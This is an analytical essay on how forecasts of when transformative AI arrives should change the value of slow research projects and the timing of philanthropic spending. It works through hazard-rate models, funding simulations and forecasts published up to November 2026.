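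Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, describe the same effect in populations. The longer former prisoners have been free without reoffending, the less likely they are to reoffend in the following year. This may be because each of them gradually reforms, but it would also happen if each person's risk stayed constant and some people had a higher risk than others. The high-risk people would tend to reoffend sooner, so those who remained would be increasingly low-risk. Similarly, the hazard in a forecast can fall over time even if the forecaster doesn't expect AI progress to slow down.

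Vaupel and Yashin also consider a population in which some members are immune and the rest face a rising risk, so the overall hazard rises and later falls. I think this is a natural shape for beliefs about AI. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that current methods can lead to transformative AI, with a hazard that rises in proportion to time, and a 30% chance that neither they nor any other methods ever will. If her median is ten years, her hazard peaks at about 10% a year around the ninth year and is below 1% by the twentieth. A five-year project has an 81% chance of being ready in time. A twenty-year project has a 30% chance, almost entirely because transformative AI may never arrive.

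A forecaster may have a whole range of hazards in mind instead of two. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used this kind of uncertainty to explain an oddity in how people and animals treat delayed rewards. Many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months but wouldn't choose $50 in three months over $100 in nine, although the extra wait is the same. They act as if the discount rate fell with distance. *Hyperbolic discounting* (2018) gives a plain account of Sozou's explanation. If someone's probabilities for the hazard are highest at zero and tail off exponentially, with an average of k, then averaging over all the hazards gives

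S(t) = 1/(1 + kt),

which is a hyperbola. With k at 10% a year, the median is ten years, and projects with lags of 2, 5, 10 and 20 years have chances of 83%, 67%, 50% and 33%. These lie between the constant hazard and the mixture for the shorter lags, and again for the longest one.

Some governments have applied the argument about interest rates. Freeman, Groom and Pizer note that the United Kingdom and France use discount rates that fall as the time horizon lengthens.

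Dasgupta and Maskin are less convinced by Sozou's explanation of everyday impatience. A person who plans to save for Christmas and then spends the money on a summer holiday becomes *less* patient as time passes. In Sozou's model she should become more patient, because each month that the reward remains available is evidence that the hazard is low. This is a good objection to the model as psychology, but the behavior it predicts is reasonable for a researcher. The forecaster with the mixture gives a five-year project a 63% chance today. After five years without an arrival, she should give a new five-year project an 80% chance, and she can do so without contradicting herself.

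The table of the forecaster's beliefs shows only what she should conclude from the fact that transformative AI has not arrived. A sensible forecaster will also use everything else she has seen. For example, if AI systems improved much faster than expected during a year without transformative AI, she could easily end that year with more belief in the high hazard.

### Work that matures gradually

All the figures so far assume that a project has no value until its lag has passed and full value from then on. Most research isn't like that. Suppose instead that a project of age a years has reached a share

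1 − exp(−a/τ)

of its full value, where τ (tau) is the average time that a unit of its value takes to mature. If τ is ten years, the project has 39% of its value after five years, 63% after ten and 86% after twenty.

If arrival comes when the project is a years old, people can use whatever share has matured by then. Under a constant hazard, the density of arrival at that age is h × exp(−ha). Multiplying this by the share and adding up over all ages gives

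expected share = 1 − h/(h + 1/τ) = 1/(1 + hτ).

One way to see why is to imagine a race. Each unit of value is waiting to mature, at a rate of 1/τ a year, while transformative AI is waiting to arrive, at a rate of h. The chance that the unit wins is its own rate divided by the sum of the two. (The formula has the same form as Sozou's hyperbola because both are averages of exponential curves. His average is over possible hazards, and this one is over possible waiting times.)

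With a ten-year median and τ of ten years, the project keeps 59% of its value, compared with 50% for a project with a hard ten-year lag. The average wait is the same in both cases, but under a constant hazard, maturing five years early raises the chance of being in time more than maturing five years late lowers it. A part that is ready in year five has a 71% chance of being in time, 21 points higher than in year ten, while a part that is ready in year fifteen has a 35% chance, 15 points lower than in year ten.

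The same calculation for the other forecasters gives a surprising result. These are the shares of a project's value that survive when it matures gradually:

| Arrival distribution | τ = 5 years | τ = 10 years | τ = 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed date | 86% | 63% | 39% |
| Rising hazard | 81% | 60% | 39% |
| Constant hazard | 74% | 59% | 42% |
| Lognormal | 78% | 62% | 44% |
| Mixture | 70% | 59% | 47% |

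For a hard lag of twenty years, the five forecasters' answers range from 0% to 39%. With gradual maturation over the same average time, they range from 39% to 47%. For an average of five years, the same change narrows the range from 63–100% to 70–86%. The ranges narrow because the value of a gradual project depends on an average over the whole survival curve. Forecasters with the same median differ much less about that average than about the single point that determines the value of a project with a hard lag.

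For gradual work, the median is a better guide than the earlier table suggested, but it still has to be estimated accurately. Under a constant hazard, a project with τ of ten years keeps 42% of its value if the median is five years and 74% if it is twenty.

The formula probably overstates how much value most projects keep, because it assumes that value grows fastest at the beginning. A theorist may spend three years reading and failing before she produces anything usable. If nothing is usable for three years and value then matures with τ of seven years, the average wait is still ten years, but the project keeps 55% of its value under the constant hazard, about halfway between the gradual case and the hard lag.

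A project can also be all or nothing and still have a chance of finishing early. Dasgupta and Maskin's blackbird is in this position, because the raspberries may ripen sooner than expected. Suppose a theory has a 5% chance of a breakthrough in each of ten years and is otherwise finished in the tenth. If AI's arrival has a constant hazard and a median of ten years, the theory has a 61% chance of being ready in time. A researcher who uses the planned completion date as her lag would underestimate the theory's value.

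### Choosing between the models

It rarely makes sense to believe that transformative AI will arrive on a fixed date, since nobody has good grounds for being certain of the year. Assuming a fixed date is still useful for planning, because a team can ask what it would do if arrival were exactly five years away and prepare for that case. A fixed date is also the right model for other deadlines researchers face whose dates are announced, such as a vote on a law.

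The constant hazard is the easiest to use because it needs only one number, which can be added to any other yearly discount rate. Rodríguez thinks it is probably too simple to be useful in applications on its own. It fits events like asteroid impacts, whose chance of happening in a given year doesn't depend on how long we have already waited. It would also fit transformative AI if its arrival depended only on one insight that someone could have at any time. If arrival depends instead on computing power, investment and a long run of smaller advances, the hazard should rise as these accumulate, and a constant rate with the same median arrival date will discount short projects too much and very long ones too little.

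A mixture is better when the main doubt is about which theory of AI progress is correct. Someone who can imagine being persuaded of either theory should work out the survival curve under each and average the curves, rather than use a single hazard halfway between the two.

The choice between a hard lag and gradual maturation depends on the work, not on AI forecasts. A book, a treaty or a proof is worth little until it is finished, while training new researchers or building an expanding set of tests produces something useful along the way. Many projects lie in between, and the two formulas give a reasonable range for them. For a ten-year project under a constant hazard with a ten-year median, the range is 50% to 59%, which is narrow enough that the researcher's time is better spent on estimating V.

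S(L) is enough to value a single project. The hazard is useful for updating after a year without arrival, or for comparing the arrival discount with other discount rates. Applying both to the same project counts the same risk twice. If a funder multiplies a ten-year project's value by its 50% chance of being ready in time and then takes off another 6.9% a year "for AI risk", she values the project at 25% of V instead of 50%.

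## Whether to start now or wait

So far, we have assumed that the researcher starts her project today. But she can often do something else first. Waiting lowers the loss from nearsightedness but raises the arrival discount. Whether it is better overall depends on her arrival distribution and on why later work is better aimed.

### If relevance depends on the distance to arrival

The relevance factor may depend only on the gap between the work and arrival. One reason to think so, from a commenter on *Broad Timelines*, is that it is easier to aim work at an early arrival because less will have changed by then. Suppose relevance halves for every ten years between a project's start and arrival, and the project has a maturation lag of three years.

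If the researcher knows that transformative AI will arrive in exactly ten years, a project started now has a relevance of 0.50. If she waits until year seven, three years before arrival, relevance rises to 0.81 and she still finishes just in time. Waiting makes the project 62% more valuable. When the date is known, she should always start at the last moment that leaves her time to finish.

Now suppose she assumes a constant hazard of 6.9% a year, which gives the same ten-year median. Averaged over all possible arrival dates, a project started now is worth 33% of V. If she plans to start in year seven, it is worth 20% of V, which is 62% of the value of starting now.

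The reason is that a constant hazard has no memory. If transformative AI has not arrived by year s, the chance that it takes more than another u years is

S(s + u) / S(s) = exp(−h(s + u)) / exp(−hs) = exp(−hu),

which is the chance she gives today to a wait of more than u years. So in year s, if there has been no arrival, she faces exactly the problem she faces now. Call the value of starting today W. The project will be worth W in year s if transformative AI has not arrived, and nothing if it has. The value today of a plan to start in year s is therefore

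exp(−hs) × W,

which is less than W for any delay. For a seven-year delay, exp(−hs) is 0.62.

The proof doesn't depend on the lag or on how fast relevance falls with distance. Even if relevance halved with every *year* of distance, waiting would lose value under a constant hazard, because after seven years without an arrival she would expect it to be as far away as before.

Most forecasters hold a view somewhere between a fixed arrival date and a constant hazard. The table gives the value of waiting as a percentage of the value of starting now. The rising hazard is the one described earlier, which grows in proportion to time and has a ten-year median.

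| Belief about arrival | Start in year 2 | Start in year 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certainly in year 10 | 115% | 162% |
| Year 5 or year 15, equally likely | 115% | 54% |
| Rising hazard | 96% | 64% |
| Constant hazard | 87% | 62% |

The second row shows how misleading it can be to assume a known date. The forecaster still expects arrival in ten years on average, but she can safely wait only two, because a three-year project started any later would miss the earlier date. Under the rising hazard, transformative AI does get closer as time passes, and a short delay does very little harm. Still, she gains nothing by waiting, because there is an even chance that it arrives in the first ten years.

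If the researcher could count on a warning three or four years before arrival, she could wait for it and then start with a relevance of about 0.8. Without that warning, she can wait with little loss only while the delayed work is very likely to mature before arrival.

### If the field learns as time passes

Later work may also be better aimed simply because people know more. A researcher who starts in 2026 knows about large language models, which nobody did in 2014, and this helps her whether transformative AI comes in five years or thirty. In this second model, relevance depends on the year s in which she starts, and it grows at a proportional rate of g a year. The project's value is then

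V × r(s) × S(s + L).

A short delay raises r(s) at the rate g. It also lowers the chance that the work will be ready in time, and the rate at which it does so is the hazard at the date the work would mature, since the hazard is the proportional rate at which S shrinks. The logarithm of the project's value therefore changes with the start date at a rate of

g − h(s + L).

A little more waiting pays as long as g is greater than h(s + L).

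A three-year project with a relevance of 0.5 today and a constant hazard of 6.9% gains from a five-year wait if g is 10%. Waiting raises its relevance to 0.82 and lowers the chance of being ready in time from 81% to 57%, so its value rises from 41% to 47% of V, a gain of 17%. If g is 3%, the same wait raises relevance to only 0.58, and the project's value falls to 33% of V, a loss of 18%.

If the hazard and g are both constant, the rule never gives a date to stop waiting. But relevance can't rise above 1, so it must eventually stop growing. In the 10% case, it would reach 1 just before year seven, and she should start then. Under a constant hazard, the earlier effect of distance doesn't change the rule, because it reduces the value of every start date by the same factor.

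If the hazard rises, waiting stops being worthwhile at some date, even while the field is still learning. The hazard in the table reaches 10% a little after year seven, so if g is 10%, the researcher should start a three-year project in about year four. Waiting until then makes the project 13% more valuable than it would be if she started now. She should start a ten-year project at once, because the hazard is already 13.9% in year ten, when the project would finish.

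For the forecaster who was torn between a high and a low hazard, the advice about long and short projects reverses. Her overall hazard falls from 13.3% today to 11.5% in a year and 3.3% in ten years. With g at 5%, a short delay lowers the value of a one-year project but raises that of a ten-year project. The ten-year project can succeed only if the low hazard is the true one, and in that case there is little hurry. When the hazard falls, the rule covers only short delays, so a very long delay could still make the one-year project more valuable if the field kept learning for decades.

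If the tenfold loss that Ord guessed in 2014 had built up evenly over 25 years, g would be roughly 9% a year. A constant hazard with a median arrival time of 25 years is only 2.8% a year, so waiting would have passed the test easily. Ord now gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, which implies an average hazard of 4.5% a year over that period. Waiting would still pass if g really is 9%, but by a much smaller margin.

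The model treats g as independent of what researchers do, but some of the learning comes from people who start early and find out what doesn't work, so g would fall if everyone waited. The field probably also learns most when AI is improving fastest, which is also when the hazard is likely to be highest, so a high g may be a reason to expect a high h. The model also assumes the researcher can't correct her aim halfway through. If she could, starting early would be more attractive. Finally, it ignores crowding, the fall in the value of extra work as more people join.

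It also leaves out what she does while she waits. She can't store a year of labour for later, but she can spend the year training other people or earning money to pay them. If those resources grow at ρ (rho) a year, the test becomes whether g + ρ is greater than the hazard. A funder with a 5% real return would gain from waiting in the 3% case above, because 8% is more than the 6.9% hazard. But this assumes that twice as much money always buys twice as much research. When large budgets buy less research per dollar, a funder should spread the spending over many years, and finding the best schedule takes a simulation.

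### Dickens's simulation

Michael Dickens (2021) wrote *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* to check the intuition that people should spend faster if AGI is coming sooner. He didn't trust the intuition alone because people are bad at reasoning about investments that grow exponentially.

In his simulation, all the donors to AI safety act as one. At the start of each decade, for two centuries, they choose how much of their money to spend on research, and they invest the rest. The date AGI arrives and the amount of research needed to make it safe are both unknown, and each is drawn from a lognormal distribution. If the donors have funded enough research by the time AGI arrives, their benefit is the logarithm of the money they have left; otherwise, everyone dies. The program searches for the spending schedule with the highest expected benefit.

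| Median date of AGI | Best spending, as a share of capital per year |
| --- | --- |
| In 10 years | 5% for the first decade, then 1–2% |
| About 2050 | Up to 3% |
| In 100 years | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% |

The intuition therefore still holds. If AGI is very unlikely in the coming decade, the donors save everything. They spend most heavily within a few decades of the median AGI date and slow down if that date passes without AGI. The slowdown makes sense because the hazard rate of the lognormal distribution rises and later declines.

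The spending rates are less trustworthy than their order. William Kiely objected in the comments to the value Dickens puts on leftover money. He argued that if safe AGI can protect people from later catastrophes, the future is so valuable that the donors' leftover money hardly matters, and they should simply maximise the chance of safety. Because the simulated donors value leftover money, they accept some extra risk of extinction to keep more of it.

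Dickens replied that his first draft had worked as Kiely wanted. In that draft, donors also spent faster when AGI was near, but they spent a much larger share each decade, and sometimes everything at once around the decade of greatest risk. He changed the model because a preference for fast spending is unsurprising when the money has no other use. He thought the result was stronger if the same pattern appeared when the money did have another use, though he didn't claim the new version was more realistic. He defended the finding that nearer dates call for faster spending, but conceded that the 5% ceiling depends on a debatable assumption.

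Another commenter, Alex HT, asked how the model would apply to labour, which he thought was scarcer than money. Dickens answered that people can't save labour for later. After Alex HT explained that he meant recruiting more people, Dickens agreed that this was like investing. He tried an example in which the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruiting yields 20% a year, and the median date is 2050. The best plan was to only recruit until 2050, and then to put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. When he allowed for researchers continuing to work after their first project, the plan up to 2080 was much the same, though he wasn't sure he had modelled this correctly.

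In that example, there would be a 50% chance that AGI arrived before anyone had done any research. The plan follows from the assumption that research is worthless until there is enough of it. A field with 1% of the labour it needs, growing at 20% a year, would have only about 6% after a decade, so it would probably fail if AGI came early, whatever it did. If a small amount of early research would help a little, as most researchers presumably believe about their own work, it would be worth preparing for early AGI.

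### Cook and Corlouer's simulation

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 model, by Tristan Cook and Guillaume Corlouer, every bit of research helps. The model has a single funder, who spends continuously on research and influence and cares only about making AGI go well.

The model uses a lognormal distribution for AGI's arrival date. For each possible date, it multiplies the probability of arrival by the chance of success given how well prepared people are by then. It also subtracts 2% a year for other catastrophes and similar risks that would make the work useless. The best spending schedule gives the largest total over all dates. Money the funder hasn't spent when AGI arrives counts for nothing, so the arrival discount applies to savings.

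The stock of research grows with spending and also decays. With the inputs that Cook and Corlouer chose,

yearly change in research = (yearly spending)^0.3 − 0.03 × (research so far).

The power of 0.3 means that returns diminish. Doubling spending in a given year raises that year's new research by only 23%, so it is better to spend steadily than to save everything for one large push. The benefit of waiting is that unspent money grows, by 20% a year at first, slowing towards 8.5%. Influence works similarly to research but loses value faster, with a half-life of under three years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

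The model combines research and influence into a measure of preparedness, and the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Early spending raises that chance only a little if the funder is far down the flat lower part of the curve, and much more once the steep part is within reach.

The decay term represents nearsightedness in this model. At 3% a year, research loses half its relevance in 23 years. Cook and Corlouer guessed that between 1% and 30% of the research on the language models of 2022 would still be useful if AGI came in 2050. They calculated the yearly rate over 38 years, but 2050 was only 28 years away. Over 28 years, their guess implies a decay of 4% to 16% a year, or a half-life of between four and sixteen years. Their range of uncertainty (1% to 20%) includes these faster rates, and research less tied to current systems should last longer. But their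 central value is low, and faster decay would by itself be a reason to do more of the research later.

They ran the model with three arrival distributions and three levels of difficulty. These are the approximate shares of its capital that the funder should have spent each year, on average, from 2022 to 2030:

| Difficulty of success | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
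| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

(For the last case, they also give a figure of 6.5%.) They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3% a year and concluded that the rate should be at least 5%, and in some cases up to 35%.

When success is hard, the best spending rate depends most on the arrival date. A funder with a 2030 median has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve, while one with a 2050 median has time to let the money grow first. Cook and Corlouer found only a few cases in which a funder who expects AGI soon should still save in case it comes late. These cases required a low discount rate and a chance of success that was very small now but would rise steeply with a few decades of preparation.

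Spending at the wrong rate lowers the chance of success less than the table might suggest. Compared with spending a constant 4% a year, the best schedule raised the discounted chance of success by 12% to 39% if the median was 2030, and by 2% to 12% if it was 2050. These are proportional gains, so a 12% gain would turn a 30% chance into about 34%. A funder who kept the capital constant by spending each year's growth was usually within 5% to 15% of the best result.

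A second version of the model is closer to the researcher's own choice. The community has a stock of *capacity*, which includes people, skills and trust as well as money. It can let this stock grow or spend some of it on direct work, which goes out of date quickly. With a median arrival date of 2040 or 2050, the best plan initially spent at most about 3% of capacity a year on direct work. With a 2030 median, it spent 5% to 10%. Direct work peaked *after* the most likely arrival date, which one reader found so odd that he wondered whether it was a reason to reject the model. But the model assumes that capacity grows by 40% a year at first and 20% later, far above the annual hazard in most forecasts. Anyone who accepts those growth rates should expect long waits, so the growth rates are the assumption to question.

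### Objections and outdated inputs

Cook chose values for the model's inputs, of which there are around forty, and wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". A month after publication, he added a version that drew nearly all the inputs at random from ranges. The best constant rate across all these draws was 4% to 6% a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% until 2030 and 6% afterwards. Cook warned that he had used few samples. Still, these figures summarize his views better than the 35%, which applies only with both early arrival and a hard problem.

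The economist Phil Trammell thought the general approach was sound for someone who controlled the whole AI safety budget, but not for a donor who controls part of it. Such a donor has to consider how other donors will respond, which makes this a game theory problem. Trammell treats it as one in his own work and reaches different conclusions. Cook agreed that this was a fair point but guessed that assuming a single funder was a good enough approximation, because AI safety funders share a goal.

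Trammell also found mistakes that he considered large enough to make the numbers unreliable. He gave the example of the model's optional "fire alarm" before AGI, where the value of spending after the alarm seemed to depend on whether money was counted in dollars or in millions of dollars, which can't be right. Cook replied that the main results assumed no spending after an alarm, so this mistake wouldn't affect the table above. It could still affect the finding that an alarm would raise the expected benefit by 36% to 56%, as well as the version with random inputs, which also allows such spending. In a later comment, Cook called this part of the model "subtly problematic" and said that he had not computed corrected results.

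Cook and Corlouer themselves say the model's biggest weakness is that it leaves out research other people would do anyway, such as work in universities. If there is a lot of this research, the funder's schedule hardly matters. The problem is most serious for late arrival dates, because outsiders then have more time to contribute.

Neither simulation includes a delay between spending money and having usable research. Dickens assumes money turns into research instantly, and in Cook and Corlouer's equations, spending adds to the stock of research at once. If results take three years to become usable, money spent in the last three years before arrival is wasted too, so both models leave out a reason to spend early.

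Some of Cook and Corlouer's financial inputs soon went out of date. They started from $32.3 billion of wealth committed to effective altruism, including $17 billion from Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after they published. Their 20% growth rate was based on the same total. Without his fortune, growth since 2015 would have been about 6% or 7% a year, close to the 5% they had labelled highly pessimistic. A smaller starting fund lowered their best spending rate. Growth of 5% also lowered it, though it was still above what funders were spending.

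But Cook also noted that public forecasts of AGI had moved earlier, which would raise the best rate. He had hoped to publish a new version with both changes but never computed the corrected results, so 5% to 35% is best read as the output of one set of guesses from October 2022.

### What a wrong arrival date costs

In *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, Cook (2022) used the same model to test whether it is worth a researcher's time to improve her forecast. He compared two arrival distributions, with medians of 2027 and 2039. He worked out the best schedule for each, then calculated how well a funder would do by following the schedule made for the other distribution.

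According to his summary, a funder who is nearly certain of the later distribution and then becomes convinced of the earlier one expects to do 40% better by changing the schedule to match than by keeping the old schedule. A funder who moves in the other direction expects to do 20% better. These figures come from worked examples at medium difficulty, which gave gains of 35% and 20% in the spending model and 45% and 18% in the capacity model.

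The post's analysis contradicts its summary. According to the analysis, the gains are greater for people who are very confident of *early* arrival and turn out to be wrong, but the summary has it the other way around. Either could be true. Someone who wrongly expects a late arrival may be caught with unspent money, while someone who wrongly expects an early one gives up years of growth. The post doesn't resolve the conflict, so it gives no good reason to think that one mistake is worse than the other.

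In both accounts, small corrections hardly matter. Changing one's credence in the earlier distribution by less than ten percentage points brought little or no gain, and even a move from 40% to 60% changed the best schedule very little. A fifty-fifty mixture already has a median of 2030 and a one-in-four chance of arrival after 2041, so its schedule has to allow for both early and late arrival. Cook concluded that forecasting work is most useful to people who are confident in their dates but could easily be persuaded to change them.

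He was less sure of these results than of the original ones. He also thought funders were spending too little even for the 2039 median, so they had a reason to spend more whichever distribution was right.

### The argument since 2022

Dickens (2026) returned to the question in *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, using a simpler model to plan his own giving. He assumes that money will be useless after AI transforms the world. He also assumes that if he knew the date, he would give the same amount every year until then, because early gifts can have compounding effects and later ones can draw on better information.

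If he thought the date was equally likely to be five or ten years away, he would budget half his money for each case, giving 15% of his starting wealth in each of the first five years and 5% in each of the next five. With a median of seven years, he found he should give about 20% of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. A lognormal distribution and a more spread-out one gave similar answers. He recommends recalculating each year to account for new information.

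This is about four times the highest rate in his 2021 model, though the two models have similar arrival dates. Most of the increase probably comes from dropping the assumption that leftover money has value, which Kiely had criticised. Because Dickens now assumes that giving is spread evenly instead of deriving this, the new figure is not evidence about the best balance between acting early and learning more.

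The new model also leaves out investment returns. One commenter thought this a serious gap, because some funds that invest in AI companies could be expected to return 50% to 100% a year. Dickens replied that a few very good years are no reason to expect more of them. He usually assumes 5% after inflation, which would hardly change his answer. The disagreement matters a lot for the waiting rule, because a 5% return is below the hazard in many forecasts, while a 50% return is above the hazard in almost all of them.

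Whether money will be worth anything after arrival is just as uncertain. ScienceMon (2025), in *Do short AI timelines demand short Giving timelines?*, asked whether to give faster to global health charities because either outcome of superintelligence would make later gifts pointless. Cook replied that he expected capital to lose its usefulness and favoured giving faster. Another reader, Caleb Maresca, disagreed, arguing that if AI replaces most human labour, people may be poor unless they already own capital, and a donor who had saved could help many more of them. Jackson Wagner described an intermediate period when AI is changing society quickly but people can still influence the result. Donors would then see more clearly what was important, but so would everyone else, and the best opportunities might no longer be neglected.

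By 2026, this had become a dispute about how quickly large donors should give. *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* (Carol N, 2026) describes a draft in which Will MacAskill estimated that a large donor might want to give away 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Carol N and her colleagues thought it should be 30% to 50%. Spread evenly over the time left, MacAskill's figure comes to about 1.5% a year and theirs to 9% to 15%.

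MacAskill expects that investments in AI could bring very high returns. Carol N agrees, but replies that future donors who take AI seriously already hold the same investments, so the total money available for these causes will grow even faster than any one donor's savings. *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) similarly argues for giving sooner because a public share offering could let employees of the AI company Anthropic give away large sums. If so, a donor who waits will have more money, but each dollar will achieve less, so comparing only the return with the hazard overstates the value of waiting.

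The version of Carol N's reply on Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, adds that donors need years to learn what to fund and to increase their giving, however much money is available. They learn which grants work by making some and evaluating them later, and few can go quickly from giving small amounts to giving huge ones. Even money therefore has a maturation lag, and some of the growth in g depends on donors having already started.

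## What current forecasts imply for slow research

To value her ten-year theory, the researcher needs to replace the invented 5% a year with a real forecaster's arrival distribution. Several forecasters publish estimates. Some give the chance of arrival by each of several dates, which is enough for a rough survival curve, while others give only a median. Almost all of them forecast slightly different events.

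### Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions

Daniel Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. According to *Broad Timelines*, in March 2026 he gave a 28% chance that AI matching the top human experts at virtually every cognitive task would arrive during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. Those terms end roughly three, seven and eleven years after March 2026, so his survival probabilities for those lags are 72%, 37% and 24%.

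His average hazard is about 12% a year in the current term, 17% in the next and 11% in the third. He also gives a 10% chance that the wait is longer than 25 years, which implies an average hazard of about 6% a year after 2037. So he thinks the yearly risk will peak in the early 2030s and then fall if the wait continues.

Ord's 80% interval for the arrival of transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. He also gives a one-in-five chance that it arrives within five years, and his median is 2038. Together, these figures imply that the probability that it has not yet arrived is about 90% after three years, 80% after five and 50% after twelve. The average hazard is 3.5% a year for the first three years, about 6% for the next two, 7% for the seven after that, and below 2% for the rest of the interval.

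| Maturation lag | Ready in time, Kokotajlo (March 2026) | Ready in time, Ord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | 72% | 90% |
| 5 years | 52% | 80% |
| 7 years | 37% | 70% |
| 11 years | 24% | 53% |

Kokotajlo's five-year figure and Ord's seven- and eleven-year figures are interpolations that assume a constant hazard rate between the nearest published points. The 52% is probably a little high, because Ord reports Kokotajlo's median as 2030.

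On Kokotajlo's forecast, Ord's five-year book would keep only about half its value. An eleven-year project has to be 1.7 times as good as a three-year one on Ord's forecast, and three times as good on Kokotajlo's. These requirements differ a lot, but an unusually promising project could meet even the higher one.

### Experts, crowds and a sceptic

Surveys of larger groups give later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, requiring AI to be better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. If it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050.

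Without that condition, the chance of arrival by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%, so the chance of no arrival by then is about 60%. This is approximate because the median probability and the median date may come from different people. The superforecasters, generalists with strong forecasting records, gave 2047 on the same condition.

In late July 2026, the median forecast for the first general AI system on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, was October 2032, based on about 1,900 forecasters. A separate question used a less demanding definition, "weakly general" AI, and had about 1,800 forecasters and a median of August 2028, about four years earlier. *Broad Timelines* notes that the average wait forecast on the site had fallen from about 50 years to about 5 within half a decade.

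Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, argues for a longer wait in an essay that Sharmake reposted. He wrote it soon after *AI 2027* appeared in 2025. His median estimate for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it about a 30% chance of happening within 10. Both figures closely match a constant hazard of about 3.5% a year.

Erdil estimates that the world pays about $20 trillion a year in wages for work people could do remotely. If the chip maker Nvidia's revenue kept growing at its recent exponential rate, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects growth to slow well before then, as it did for internet companies after 2000. He also doubts that AI could speed up its own development tenfold through software alone, because AI research needs computing power and real-world data as well as ideas. One reader objected that Nvidia's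 revenue measures what companies put into AI and is weak evidence of how much labour AI replaces. This objection weakens the calculation but doesn't obviously make the wait shorter.

| Forecast | Event | 3 years | 7 years | 11 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | First general AI system | 72% | 46% | 29% |
| Erdil, 2025 | All remote work automated | 90% | 78% | 68% |
| Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AGI, demanding definition | 94% | 86% | 79% |

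The rows for Metaculus and for the experts assume a constant hazard because each uses only one point from the forecast distribution. They could easily be wrong by ten percentage points or more. Still, a seven-year project loses only about a seventh of its value to the arrival discount on the experts' forecast. Sharmake drew a similar conclusion from Erdil's essay, arguing that slow theoretical agendas, and even efforts to raise human intelligence, have time to work if decades are available.

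### The forecasts of November 2026

All of those forecasts predate a report that METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, released on 5 November 2026. Four of its researchers had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), they concluded that Anthropic's AI progress, measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years. They attributed most of the speedup to help from the AI models themselves.

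Five days later, Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published a forecast that an automated AI researcher was likely in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028, if nobody deliberately slowed development much. That leaves a 35% to 65% chance that such AI will not have arrived after fourteen months. It corresponds to a 31% to 60% chance of arrival in the first year, compared with the 10% that Kokotajlo, a co-author, had given in March.

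Applying this to longer projects requires an assumption about what happens if 2027 passes without an arrival. If we take the middle of their range, 50%, and assume that from 2028 the hazard returns to the rates in Kokotajlo's March forecast, a one-year project begun in November 2026 has a 54% chance of being ready in time. The chance falls to 39% for a three-year project, 21% for a seven-year project and 14% for an eleven-year project.

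These losses are heavy, but they are almost equal for three-year and eleven-year projects, because the extra probability of arrival lies in the first fourteen months, before either project would be ready. An eleven-year project has to be 2.8 times as good as a three-year one, slightly less than in March, but a three-year project now has to be 1.9 times as good as a six-month one, up from 1.3. Someone who accepts the November forecast therefore has good reason to look for work that produces results within months, but no new reason to give up an eleven-year project for a three-year one.

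Outsiders can't check the central estimate in METR's report because Anthropic redacted the most important data, on the grounds that competitors could use it. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. METR's range for the overall speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, according to Lifland and colleagues, who tried several ways of extrapolating and got dates for the automated researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on figures that AI companies report about themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

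Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* is the most detailed dissent. Naam compared the forecasts with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of research tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's measurements would predict. Naam argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

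He used little or no data from Anthropic, which had not released comparable figures, while METR's report covers only Anthropic. Both could be right if Anthropic is ahead, or if faster progress on tests doesn't carry over to ordinary research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took an intermediate view in *Quickly, There's No Time*. He put the chance of a fully automated AI researcher in 2027 not far below 50%, and warned that some people were treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome rather than a real possibility.

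### Which event ends the useful period

The relevance of a survival probability depends on the event it refers to. Mowshowitz lists half a dozen candidates, including AI taking over AI research, the point after which human decisions no longer matter, and a visible takeover. For a researcher, the relevant event is the last moment when someone could still use her results, which depends on what the results are for.

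The earliest milestone in wide use is the *automated coder*, AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave it a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. On this forecast, a project with a lag of three and a half years has about a 40% chance of producing its result before the automated coder arrives. But people can still use a safety result after programming has been automated, so for nearly all research this milestone is too early a deadline.

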